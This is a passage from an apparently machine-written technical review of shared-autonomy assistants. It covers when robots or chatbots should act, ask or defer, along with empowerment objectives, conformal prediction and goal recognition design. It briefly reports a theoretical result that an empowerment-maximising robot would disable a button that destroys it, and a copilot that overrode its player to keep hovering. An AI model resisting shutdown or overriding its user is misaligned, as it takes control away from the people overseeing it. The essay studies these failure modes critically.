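The value of a proposal also depends on which kind of error the person tends to make. At a belief of 0.967, a proposal to a careless approver, who lets through 30% of bad actions but refuses only 2% of good ones, is worth 9.3 seconds, which is still better than acting unasked. A proposal to a nervous approver, who refuses 30% of good actions and lets through only 2% of bad ones, is worth 6.8 seconds, because most of this person's refusals are mistakes once the assistant is nearly always right.

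In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, making a robot less certain than its evidence warranted strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

In both analyses, the robot tries to maximise the person's own utility. *From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) lets the person and the assistant value outcomes differently. It separates proposing an action from evaluating it and carrying it out. The person's response can depend on how much attention they can spare and how much autonomy the assistant has. If the person accepts a proposal, they carry it out themselves under what the paper calls advice, while the robot carries it out under authorization. In both cases, a person who rejects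 the proposal chooses what to do instead.

In one example with three bridges, the person counts a later reward at only a fifth of its value and would choose a safe bridge worth 16.6 points. The robot, acting alone, would choose another bridge, worth 120. It can also advise the person to take the third, which is worth 132 if they accept. If they refuse, they take the safe one. Advice is therefore worth more than acting alone only if the person accepts at least 90% of the time. At an acceptance rate of 20%, which Shekhar and colleagues use to illustrate low attention, advice is worth about 40 points.

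The figure of 132 depends on valuing an accepted proposal over the long term. The third bridge is worth only 14.7 under the person's own discounting, which is less than the safe one. Someone who refuses the advice may therefore not be making a mistake by their own standards, and the off-switch argument leaves open whose standard should count.

Shekhar and colleagues also simulated navigation on a grid with a modelled person. Near one bridge, the chance that the person would accept advice to cross rose from 47% at the lowest of five attention levels to 86% at the highest. Their planner recommended crossing only at the two highest levels and suggested another move at the lower three. An assistant that ignored attention would have given the same advice to someone who was unlikely to take it.

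### Making the next input more informative

An assistant can also get better evidence without asking anything. Suppose both cups are ahead, one to the left and one to the right, and the joystick is in a mode that moves the hand only forward and back. A forward push carries no information about the goal. In a sideways mode, if 70% of pushes point to the intended cup, a push removes on average 0.12 bits of the 1 bit of uncertainty. If 90% do, it removes 0.53 bits. Switching to the sideways mode early gives the assistant this evidence sooner.

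Gopinath and Argall (2020), in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*, built an assistant that switches control modes on request to make the person's goal clearer. For each direction of movement, it simulates how the probability of each goal would change if the person moved the robot's hand that way. It scores each direction by how high the top probability would rise, how far apart the probabilities would be, and how quickly they would keep diverging. It then selects the control mode whose directions have the best total score.

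Eight people tried the assistant's mode selection on a real robot arm, using a joystick and a head array, a headrest containing three switches. They could change modes themselves or press a button to let the assistant choose. With the head array, they needed significantly fewer button presses than when they made every mode change themselves. With the joystick, they made fewer manual mode changes, but the presses to request help offset the reduction. Tasks took about as long either way. People succeeded in 92.5% of trials with the assistant's mode selection and 97.9% without it, and 13 of the 14 failures came in the harder of two tasks, pouring from a cup and then putting it down.

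Each request took 2 to 2.5 seconds to compute, which may have been part of the problem. In the two-cup example, watching and committing saves only 1.9 seconds from the start, so that delay would cancel the benefit. Participants also often requested a mode and then left it without moving the robot, so the assistant learned nothing. Gopinath and Argall suggest that participants may not have understood how their inputs helped the assistant. Most participants preferred having the option, but only half found it user-friendly.

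In a later design, Gopinath and colleagues let the assistant move the robot as well as switch modes, and replaced the hand-designed scores with mutual information:

I = Σ belief(g) Σ P(input | state, g) × log [P(input | state, g) / P(input | state)]

This measures how much the next input should reduce uncertainty about the goal. The figures of 0.12 and 0.53 bits come from this measure. The likelihood allows for slips on the control device, so a movement that people often make by accident counts as weaker evidence. The assistant subtracts a penalty for distance from the likely goals, so that it doesn't seek information far from where the person probably wants to go.

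The person and the assistant take turns. On its turn, the assistant moves to the most informative nearby state if its belief about the goal is too spread out, and otherwise moves towards the most likely goal. In the comparison condition, it always moved towards the most likely goal. Nine people steered a simulated robot with a sip-and-puff device over 432 trials, half in each condition. When the assistant sought information, participants made fewer mode switches, took fewer turns and finished sooner.

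Participants rated the information-seeking assistant better at working out their goal, but felt the other one was more effective at helping them move towards it. Their workload ratings did not differ significantly (32.75 against 34.45). A detour that improves the assistant's estimate of the goal can feel less helpful than a direct move, even when it shortens the task.

### Showing the person what the assistant has inferred

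If people can see what the assistant has inferred, they can correct it when it is wrong and stop giving input when it is right. Mullen and colleagues used an augmented-reality headset that draws the likely paths of a robot arm over the person's view of the room. A path becomes more orange as the robot's belief in that path's goal rises, and fades out as the belief approaches zero.

The display doesn't help when the person is looking elsewhere, so the robot also has to decide when to call for attention through the wristband described earlier. It does so when the following quantity passes a threshold:

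C(state) = Σ belief(g) × [Q(state, best action for g, g) − Q(state, robot's action, g)]

This is the average loss from acting on the present belief instead of the true goal. If the goal will become known after the next step anyway, as hindsight optimization assumes, this is also the value of an answer that identifies the goal with certainty. A robot that uses hindsight optimization to choose its movements can therefore still use the same values to decide when to ask for guidance.

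In the earlier layout, with two equally likely cups 40 cm ahead of the hand and 30 cm to either side, moving 1 cm straight ahead loses 0.2 cm of progress compared with moving directly towards the intended cup. This loss grows as the hand advances, reaching 0.5 cm when the hand is about 17 cm short of being level with the cups and 1 cm when it is level. With a threshold of 0.5 cm, the wristband would give no prompt for the first 23 cm. It would then prompt for a push to the left or right, because that input has the highest mutual information.

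Ten people used the system while playing a game in which they tracked a moving target with a mouse. The game's screen was at a right angle to the robot, so they couldn't watch both at once. Mullen and colleagues compared the headset alone, the wristband alone, the two together, and a window on the game's screen that displayed the robot's beliefs and printed an alert when the robot needed help.

With the headset and wristband together, people spent less time steering than in any other condition, and the robot's final probability for the right goal was higher relative to steering time. The headset alone didn't reduce steering time compared with the window. People scored higher in the game with the wristband, whether or not they also had the headset. A well-timed interruption seems to be less of a burden than repeatedly checking on the robot. Every condition gave some feedback, so the study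 doesn't show how much better any of them is than no feedback. Some participants also found the headset uncomfortable.

### Learning from data when to ask

Calculating the value of information requires reliable probabilities, but a language model's confidence is often too high. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, avoids this problem by checking the model's confidence against past cases with known answers. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used it in an early system called KnowNo. In one example, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when two bowls are on the counter, one of them metal.

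A language model proposes four next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives a confidence for each option. To set a cutoff beforehand, the designers collect calibration cases and score each one as 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct option. They then choose one of these scores as the cutoff, based on the target success rate.

For example, with 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the cutoff is the 90th-lowest score. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a model confidence of at least 0.2. It carries out the option if only one remains and asks the person to choose if several do. With two cups, it would ask at confidences of 0.70 and 0.30 but act at 0.845 and 0.155.

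The set of remaining options contains the correct one at least as often as the target requires, even if the model's confidence is badly inflated. Poorly calibrated confidence leads to larger sets and more questions. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrated on the lowest confidence the model gave to a correct option at any step. KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less human help than the methods they compared it with.

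The guarantee holds only if new situations resemble the calibration cases and people answer correctly. If the target is 85%, the robot asks in half of all cases, and one answer in ten is wrong, the guaranteed success rate falls to 80%. The rule also ignores how long a question takes. In the example above, it would act at 0.845 even if a fully reliable answer took one second and was worth 4.7 seconds. It would ask at 0.70 even if the question took 9 seconds and was worth at most 7.1. Conformal prediction controls how often the robot fails, but a designer still has to decide how much questioning is acceptable to achieve that.

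KnowNo also assumes that the robot can carry out whatever the person chooses. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops this assumption. The robot draws ten possible movements from its control policy, predicts the result of each with a learned simulator, and has one AI model describe the results in words. A second model compares the descriptions with the instruction, and the robot uses conformal prediction to narrow the options, which include "none of the above". If one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take over the controls and uses the correction to improve its policy.

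The models were poor judges of when to ask. When Yuan and colleagues had the model state its confidence directly, it was often overconfident. When they prompted it to reason step by step first, it tended to see ambiguity everywhere, and with some ways of choosing the set it asked a question nearly every time. They got better results by having the model list what the person might mean and estimate how likely each meaning was, then score the options separately under each one:

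P(option) = Σ P(option | meaning) × P(meaning | instruction)

A person might ask the robot to put a block in the hole on their "dominant-hand side". If all ten movements lead to the right-hand hole, a model that scores them directly tends to choose that hole. A model that first lists the possible meanings of the request also includes the case where the person is left-handed and none of the movements is correct.

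With a target of 85%, this method produced sets that contained the correct options at least 85% of the time across one simulated and two real tasks. The robot also asked fewer unnecessary questions. In the real tasks, asking for clarification raised success on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points compared with a similar system that never asked. That is three more successes in 20 trials, so the size of the gain is very uncertain.

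The robot also needed less physical correction. When it placed cups in bins, people intervened for 6% of steps on average, compared with 10% when they watched and stepped in as they saw fit, and 16% when the robot called for help whenever several versions of its policy disagreed. Yuan and colleagues counted a spoken clarification as a single step because they considered answering easier than steering. The comparison would be less favourable for someone who finds speaking difficult or is busy with another task.

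### Assuming or asking in conversation

A chatbot faces the same choice when a request is unclear, but it can often answer under an assumption and let the person correct it. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, covers both options. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, says an earlier version included a guideline to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate.

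The 29 October 2026 version of ChatGPT's manual of ethics and values is founded on faithfulness to human intent, which means more than following instructions literally. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes one of the manual's examples, in which a person is comparing job offers. The model may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes these assumptions visible and lets the person correct them.

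*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by thezvi, reports that the new version of the spec also describes when the model should do something else. If a question is ambiguous, the model should cover the possible readings where it can, which is the conversational form of hedged help. It should check with the person when they might not endorse their own request on reflection, or when there is a new opportunity they might want. It should also seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative.

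A visible assumption works like a proposal the person can veto, except that they spend some time on the answer before rejecting it. In the two-cup example at a belief of 0.70, suppose that announcing the assumed cup lets the person stop wrong help after losing 3 seconds instead of 20. Helping is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 3 = 6.1 seconds, compared with 1 second without the announcement. Asking a question that reveals the goal with certainty would be better only if it took less than 3.9 seconds. If the mistake is hard to undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file, announcing the assumption helps only if the model waits for a reply before acting.

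The Spec describes what OpenAI aims for. The company acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

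## Helping without inferring a goal

Waiting, hedging, signalling and asking all rely on a list of possible goals, and most also rely on a model of how the person behaves under each one. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) argue in *AvE* for using neither. If the person's goal is missing from the list, or the person doesn't act as the model assumes, the assistant can become confident in the wrong goal and pursue it.

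Some help is useful whatever the person's goal. In an example from Du and colleagues, a robot operates four doors, and a person wants to go through door C. A robot that tries to infer the goal guesses B by mistake. A robot that tries to give the person more places to go opens both B and C. Opening A or D wouldn't add any, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C.

### Counting the futures a person can choose

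Empowerment measures how much a person's actions can influence what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined it in 2005 as a channel capacity, the most information that a channel can carry. The input to the channel is the person's next T actions, and the output is the state of the world after them:

empowerment(state) = maximum over p(actions) of I(actions; state after T steps)

As before, I is mutual information, but here it is between the person's actions and the resulting state rather than between their next input and their goal. The maximum is over every way the person could choose their actions, so the formula does not depend on their goal.

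If the effect of every action is certain, empowerment is log₂ of the number of states the person can reach in T steps. Suppose a person on a 5 × 5 grid can stay put or move one square in any of four directions, and T is 2. From the centre they can reach 13 squares, which is 3.7 bits. From a corner they can reach 6, or 2.6 bits. If heavy blocks fill both squares next to the corner, they can only stay where they are, so their empowerment is 0. An assistant that slides one block to the next free square raises it to 1.6 bits without knowing where the person is going.

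Empowerment also rises when a device becomes more reliable, even if the hand can only reach the same places as before. For example, a joystick might sometimes move the hand the opposite way, and an assistant might steady it so that the hand moves the intended way 90% of the time instead of 70%. By the earlier figures for noisy pushes, each push would then carry 0.53 bits instead of 0.12.

### Clearing paths and steadying a spacecraft

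Du and colleagues add empowerment, multiplied by a weight, to any other reward the assistant has, such as one for avoiding collisions. They first tested this on a grid where a simulated person was hemmed in by blocks that only the assistant could move. The table compares the empowerment assistant with one that inferred goals, over 100 randomly placed goals. The step counts leave out failed trials.

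| Assistant | Success from a corner | Steps | Success from the centre | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 4.4 | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% | 4.5 | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every square | 90% | 4.4 | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 5.2 | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference was the better method when the list was short and correct. It failed when the assistant moved a block onto the true goal. The simulated person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, and both stayed stuck until the trial timed out at 1,000 steps. A real person would probably signal that the block was in the way, so goal inference may get stuck less often with real people than it did in this test.

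The second test used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft with three thrusters onto a site marked by flags. A software copilot shared the controls but couldn't see the site. Computing empowerment exactly would have been too slow, so Du and colleagues simulated ten random sequences of actions from the current state and measured how widely the end positions varied. Twenty people played 50 rounds with a copilot trained with this measure as a bonus and 50 with a copilot trained without it. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without.

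The copilot had learned to stabilise the spacecraft without being programmed to. Participants said that it made parts of the game easier, but some of their comments suggest that the added stability left them with weaker control of the sideways thrusters.

### Weighing futures by what people do

Because the original definition takes a maximum, it counts options the person would never use. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) replaces that definition with effective empowerment, the mutual information between the person's current action and a later state under the person's actual behaviour. The assistant maximises the discounted sum of this quantity over time.

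Their program estimates it by learning two predictions of the future, one that takes the person's latest action into account and one that doesn't. The assistant's reward is the logarithm of the ratio between them. If a push to the left raises the chance of ending up with the left cup from 50% to 90%, the reward for that outcome is log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits.

Myers and colleagues also proved a link between this objective and what people want. For a noisily rational person and a long enough horizon,

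√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward

so high empowerment guarantees the person at least some reward on average. The proof assumes that every state is reachable and that the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states. The second assumption is itself a prior over goals. And because the guarantee covers only the average, it allows an assistant to serve people with unusual goals badly.

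In the cooking game Overcooked, Myers and colleagues' assistant scored higher with a simulated partner than any of the alternatives in all three kitchens. In the most cramped kitchen, it scored 91, compared with 39 for an assistant that inferred the reward and 69 for one that acted at random. The reward-inferring assistant did no better than the random one in two of the kitchens and only slightly better in the third, so beating it is weak evidence against goal inference in general. The researchers did not test their method with real people.

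### Writing up to the next decision

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a language model that completes a programmer's code. Such assistants often write a long block that starts out right but then implements something the programmer didn't want. Ellis and colleagues wanted theirs to write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

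They took finished programs, cut each at a random point, and had a language model estimate the probability of each remaining piece of text. They then trained the assistant on the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above a threshold, about 0.80 in their simulations. If the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.40, the running product is 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.36, so the training example stops after the third piece. This relates to empowerment because a predictable action carries little information about the future, so the person loses little influence by leaving it to the assistant.

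This is a confidence threshold on the person's next words instead of on their goal. Suppose there is a 0.70 chance that a programmer is writing one function and a 0.30 chance that they are writing another. Text that both functions need has a probability near 1, so the assistant writes it. Text that only the first needs has a probability of at most 0.70, so the assistant stops there if its threshold is higher. It hedges between the two functions and then waits, without listing them.

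In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to an untrained version of the same model limited to short suggestions. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other version's, and deleted less of the text they had accepted. It also interrupted less, making about 208 suggestions per person compared with 333. The assistant in the study used a much looser threshold, about 0.06, which participants in a pilot had preferred. Ellis and colleagues tested it only on competitive programming problems and did not compare it with an assistant that infers what the programmer wants.

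Evidence from everyday use is also relevant to the choice of objective. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports large-scale evidence that conversations with AI assistants can disempower people, and suggests that training for short-term satisfaction may contribute.

### Copilots that correct the command

Other methods leave the person steering and change individual commands. In 2018, Reddy, Dragan and Levine trained a copilot by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns the value of each action by trial and error. As Du and colleagues describe it, the copilot replaces the person's command only if the best action's estimated value is higher by more than a set margin. The copilot earns reward for reaching the person's goal but has no list of goals, so it has to learn to detect the goal from the person's inputs. Du and colleagues' copilot without the empowerment bonus was of this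 kind.

In 2023, Yoneda and colleagues used a diffusion model that had learned to remove random noise added to an expert's actions. When a person gives a command, the program adds noise to it and the model then removes noise from the result, which pulls the command towards what an expert might do in that position.

The amount of noise determines how much control the person keeps. Suppose experts always steer around a post on the left or on the right, and a person steers weakly to the left. With a little noise, the cleaned-up command is almost always a firm left, but a lot of noise obscures the person's command and may produce a right turn. In either case, the copilot should avoid the average of the two routes, which would hit the post.

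Yoneda and colleagues' copilot acts at every step with a fixed amount of noise. McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, added a rule for when it should step in. The rule compares the copilot's action with the person's under every possible goal:

advantage = average over goals of sign[Q(state, copilot's action, g) − Q(state, person's action, g)]

Each goal contributes +1 if the copilot's action is better and −1 if it is worse. The copilot takes over only if the average is 1, meaning its action is better for every goal.

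In the earlier layout, where both cups are ahead of the hand, moving forward makes faster progress towards either cup than moving straight left, so a copilot that proposes moving forward may override a person who pushes left. Once the hand is directly between the cups, pushing left is the best action for reaching the left cup, so the copilot has to allow it even if the person pushed left by accident.

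This rule is very cautious. The copilot doesn't need to estimate which goal is likelier, because it acts only when there is no risk of making any listed goal harder to reach. In the timed version of the two-cup example, committing to one cup is always a mistake for someone who wants the other, so the copilot would never commit. It would never lose time, but it would also save none, while the best waiting rule saves 1.9 seconds.

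McMahan and colleagues proved that a nearly perfect person does at least as well with this help as alone. They also proved that with a person who acts almost as badly as possible, the pair does at least as well as the copilot would by itself. The theorem doesn't cover people between these extremes, so they tested the rule with eight people playing Lunar Lander:

| Control | Landed on the site | Crashed or flew off | Ran out of time | Landed elsewhere |
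|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 14.0% | 85.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Diffusion copilot always active | 68.2% | 3.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| Copilot that steps in only when better for every goal | 91.7% | 8.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The copilot that was always active prevented the most crashes, but it often kept people from landing or landed them in the wrong place. Participants found the selective version easier to use and felt that their inputs had more effect.

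Work in 2026 has brought these copilots closer to practical use on robots. *SAPS* (2026) describes Flash-Back, a faster successor to Yoneda and colleagues' method that can run in real time, and Assistron, which adds human commands to a general-purpose robot policy trained on images, language and actions. Assistron identifies the phases in which the robot needs the person, rather than the reverse. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) trains a copilot in simulation to correct a person's commands and shows that it works on delicate tasks with a real robot. The paper identifies the simulated person used in training as the limiting factor and keeps that model close to recorded human data. A copilot that doesn't explicitly estimate a goal can therefore still depend on a model of the person.

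### Options the person no longer wants

Maximizing empowerment can hinder a person who has already chosen a goal. Closing the gripper on the left cup makes it harder to take the right one, so an assistant that values only open options has a reason to prevent the grasp. Du and colleagues saw this happen in Lunar Lander. When they gave the empowerment bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because landing would end the spacecraft's ability to move elsewhere. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child. An assistant shouldn't try to stop them, even though they will have fewer choices of holiday.

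One reply is to treat empowerment as a small bonus. Du and colleagues did this, but they had to try weights from 0.00001 to 10 to find one that worked well. Ellis and colleagues' assistant mostly avoids the problem because, unlike a copilot firing a player's thrusters, it makes suggestions that a programmer can ignore.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, instead change what the assistant measures. For each possible goal g, they calculate C(g), the probability that the person will attain it, discounted for delay. The person's power is then

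power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where ζ is above 1, so that a few reliable options count for more than many unreliable ones. A robot that kept every option open but never let the person finish would make every C(g) small. Heitzig and Potham therefore expect a robot that maximises this measure to obey eventually.

It would also take people's mistakes into account. If a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and the discount factor is 0.99 per step, the discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.89 if the robot obeys at once. Asking for one confirmation raises it to 0.96, and asking for a second lowers it slightly. The measure also limits how many options the robot offers. With ζ = 2 and a person whose β is 2, the best menu has about six items, while a robot that maximised channel capacity would offer as many as it could.

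These results are proofs about small invented situations, and some of the behaviour they predict is less welcome. The robot would usually let people pause it but would usually disable a button that destroys it, because destroying it would permanently end its help. The method also needs a model of how people behave under each goal, which is one of the two things Du and colleagues hoped to avoid.

### One person's options and another's

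An assistant that helps one person reach more places can limit where someone else can go. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained assistants to help one simulated person on a 5 × 5 grid while a bystander pursued other goals. They counted the bystander as disempowered if their actions influenced the future less than they would have with an assistant that acted at random. For each row, the table gives the share of 100 layouts in which this happened.

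| What the assistant can do | Assistant maximises the user's empowerment | Assistant infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Neither method protects bystanders, but the most capable assistants did much less harm when they maximised empowerment. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop it. When the empowerment-maximising assistant calculated the user's options, it assumed the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to freeze anyone. It still caused harm in other ways, such as staying on the bystander's goal or leaving a trapped bystander in a corner.

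When Yang and colleagues had the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander gained in 52% of the layouts where they had been harmed and was not significantly affected in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward. A sum also allows one person's gain to outweigh another's complete loss. If two people have 1 bit each, the assistant would prefer to give one 5 bits and the other 0.

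Heitzig and Potham rule this out by combining people's power as −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × power), where ξ sets how much extra weight the measure gives to the people with the least power. With ξ = 1, the equal split scores 0 and the unequal one −0.04. No gain for the first person could make up for the second person losing their last bit.

### Goals hidden in the training

A copilot without an explicit goal estimate can still favour particular goals. A diffusion copilot learns from an expert's recorded actions, so it pulls every command towards the tasks the expert was doing. McMahan and colleagues' rule overrides a person's action when it is worse than the copilot's for every goal in a set. This protects the person only if their own goal is in the set. Suppose a person wants to push a bottle out of the way, but the set contains only the two cups. The push may be worse than the copilot's action for both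 cups, in which case the copilot would override it every time.

McMahan and colleagues reply that the set of possible goals doesn't have to be accurate. They simulated a robot arm with a pilot whose commands were often random. The pilot hit 1.6 targets a minute alone. The copilot raised this to 3.3 when it was given the locations where targets could appear, to 2.9 when it used possible next positions of the arm as the goals, and to 2.4 when it had learned the values of actions from only five target locations. The target locations varied, but the task was always to reach a target, so these tests don't show what would happen to someone who wanted to do something else.

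Empowerment involves a similar but less visible choice. Someone has to decide which states count as different and how far ahead to look. If the measure counts only the positions of the robot's hand, being able to choose between a full cup and an empty one in the same place adds nothing to it.

Inferring the goal seems to work better when the possible goals are few and known. Farhadi and colleagues compared BRACE, their belief-based blending system, with McMahan and colleagues' interventional copilot and a reinforcement-learning copilot based on Reddy, Dragan and Levine's method. In the cursor study, people reached the target in 98.3% of trials with BRACE, 92.5% with the interventional copilot and 89.8% with the reinforcement-learning copilot. In a simulated task with three similar-looking bins, the success rates were 86%, 68% and 74%, respectively.

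Du and colleagues accept that empowerment isn't the best method when an assistant can infer the goal accurately, and propose combining empowerment with goal inference. In their grid test, an assistant that had blocked the true goal could have moved the block away by switching to empowerment. Heitzig and Potham suggest weighting each goal in their sum by the assistant's belief in it, which would let the assistant shift gradually from general empowerment to helping with a particular goal.

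McMahan and colleagues similarly suggest dropping unlikely goals from the comparison. In the two-cup example, a copilot that ignored any goal with a probability below 5% could commit after four net inputs, when its belief in the leading cup reaches 0.967. This rule is again a confidence threshold, and how well it works depends on how soon the person's signals can raise the copilot's belief past it.

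## How quickly a goal becomes identifiable

An assistant that waits for a belief of 0.95 loses little time if the person's signals raise its belief that high within a second, but it is too late to help if this happens only as the person's hand reaches the cup. Noise causes delay by making each signal weak, so the assistant needs several of them. Delay also occurs when the person's signals fit every goal equally well for part of the task, because more of these signals add no evidence.

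### How much evidence each signal adds

In the two-cup example, each input multiplies the odds for one cup by 7/3. The logarithm of the odds is easier to work with, because evidence then adds up. An input to the left adds ln(7/3) = 0.847 to the log-odds for the left cup, and an input to the right subtracts 0.847. If the person wants the left cup, 70% of inputs add and 30% subtract, so the average gain per input is

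0.7 × 0.847 − 0.3 × 0.847 = 0.339

This average gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different the person's signals are under two goals:

D(true goal, rival) = Σ P(signal | true goal) × ln[P(signal | true goal) / P(signal | rival)]

The sum is over every signal the person could send, and the result is in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The divergence is never negative, so if the likelihood model is right, evidence favours the true goal on average. It is zero only if each signal is equally likely under both goals.

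Wald's approximation turns this rate into a waiting time. A belief of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1, or log-odds of 2.94. An assistant that stops at this level is right in 95% of cases, with log-odds of +2.94 for the true goal, and wrong in 5%, with log-odds of −2.94. The average at stopping is 2.65. At 0.339 per input, that takes about 7.8 inputs. (Real inputs come in whole steps, so the actual choice is between a lead of three, which falls just short of 95%, and a lead of four, which passes it.)

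| Inputs that point to the right cup | Average gain per input (nats) | Inputs needed for 95% accuracy | Inputs needed for 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.020 | 132 | 224 |
| 60% | 0.081 | 33 | 56 |
| 70% | 0.339 | 7.8 | 13.3 |
| 80% | 0.832 | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 1.758 | 1.5 | 2.6 |

Noise affects the number of inputs needed far more than the choice of threshold does. Raising the required accuracy from 95% to 99% takes about 70% more inputs, while lowering the share of correct inputs from 70% to 55% multiplies the number needed by 17. When inputs are only slightly better than chance, halving that advantage roughly quadruples the number needed. At one input per second, 132 inputs take more than two minutes, which is longer than most people would need to pick up the cup themselves.

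### More goals, and goals that are close together

When there are several possible goals, each wrong one becomes less probable at its own rate. The wrong goal with the smallest divergence from the true goal takes the longest to rule out, so it determines how quickly the true goal can be identified.

The number of possible goals has a surprisingly small effect on the wait. If N goals are equally likely, the true one starts at odds of 1 to N − 1, and the assistant needs an extra ln(N − 1) nats of evidence. If every rival is as easy to tell from the true goal as the second cup was, the wait is at least 6.5 inputs longer with ten goals than with two, and at least 13.6 inputs longer with a hundred.

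Crowding slows identification much more. Suppose a person pushes towards their goal with directional errors that follow a bell curve. The divergence between two goals is then the square of the angle between them, as seen from the hand, divided by twice the variance of the errors. From a point midway between two cups and 40 cm short of them, the angle is 74 degrees if the cups stand 60 cm apart but only 14 degrees if they stand 10 cm apart, so evidence about the closer pair builds up about 27 times as slowly. When the hand is 10 cm short, the angle between the closer pair has grown to 53 degrees and evidence builds up about 14 times as fast as it did at 40 cm, but most of the reach is over by then.

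*Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* gives the example of a powered wheelchair that faces several doorways. When the user's initial push is roughly towards one of them, the wheelchair infers that the user probably wants to go through it. This should work well for doorways on opposite sides of a room and badly for two that are next to each other.

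An uneven prior changes where the log-odds start, while the rate stays the same:

signals needed ≈ (ln target odds − ln prior odds) / D

If the assistant starts with a probability of 0.9 that the person wants the left cup, one net input to the left raises it above 0.95. A person who wants the right cup has to give seven net inputs to the right before the assistant is as confident of that goal.

### When more time brings no evidence

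If two goals call for the same action, the divergence between them is zero and the log-odds don't change, however long the assistant watches. Ties between equally good actions can also limit what the assistant can infer from a literal reading of the person's behaviour, as in the block-building game of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac.

Aronson and Admoni showed with a robot on a plane that missing evidence about a person's goal does harm only when the assistant's best motion depends on the goal but the person's input doesn't.

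*Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) introduced worst-case distinctiveness, a measure of how long a person's goal can stay ambiguous. It is the largest number of steps a person can take along a shortest path to one goal while still being on a shortest path to another. A designer can calculate it from the layout in advance.

Their main example is an airport hall with one entrance and two gates, one for domestic and one for international flights. In a simple version, both gates are four steps ahead of the entrance, one two steps to the left and the other two steps to the right. People can move forward or sideways, so each gate is six steps away and can be reached by 15 shortest paths. A passenger can walk forward four steps before having to turn toward a gate, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4.

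A single barrier directly in front of the entrance reduces it to 0. Every passenger must now start with a step to the left or right, and that step shows which gate they want. Five of the 15 shortest paths to each gate begin with a sideways step, so nobody has to walk further than before.

To calculate the measure, Keren and colleagues imagine two people who set out together for different goals and get a small discount on every step they share. The discount is too small to make either of them take a longer path, but it keeps them together for as long as their shortest paths allow. The measure is the number of steps they share before they separate, which ordinary planning software can find. With more than two goals, the program repeats the calculation for every pair of goals and takes the largest value.

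Keren and colleagues then searched benchmark problems for actions they could forbid without lengthening the shortest path to any goal. They found a way to shorten the ambiguous stretch in 47% of problems in one set of grid mazes, 21% in another, 14% of delivery problems and 9% of block-stacking problems. In the mazes and delivery problems, the average reduction was about three and a half steps.

The worst case can also be much longer than the typical one. If passengers in the original hall chose at random among their 15 shortest paths, they would take 1.3 forward steps on average before turning. But people who steer robot arms tend to start by moving forward, as Aronson and Admoni noted, and that is close to the worst case.

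In a tabletop task, changing the interface can serve the same purpose as the barrier. If the joystick starts in a mode that controls sideways motion, as Gopinath and Argall's mode selection might choose, the push that helps identify the goal comes first.

Keren and colleagues assume that people always take a shortest path, that each action has a predictable effect, and that the observer sees every step. Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. Keren, Gal and Karpas, in *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents*, adapt the measure to people who take longer routes, by accident or on purpose. *Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions* covers steps the observer misses and where to place sensors so that the visible steps reveal the goal sooner.

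With noisy inputs, the time needed to identify a goal is the ambiguous stretch plus the time it then takes to gather enough evidence. Suppose the first four inputs in the two-cup example are forward pushes that fit both cups, and after that 70% of inputs point to the intended cup. Reaching 95% accuracy then takes about 12 inputs instead of 8. A better layout or control mode can remove the four ambiguous inputs, but only clearer signals can reduce the number needed after them.

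### Reading joystick and breath inputs

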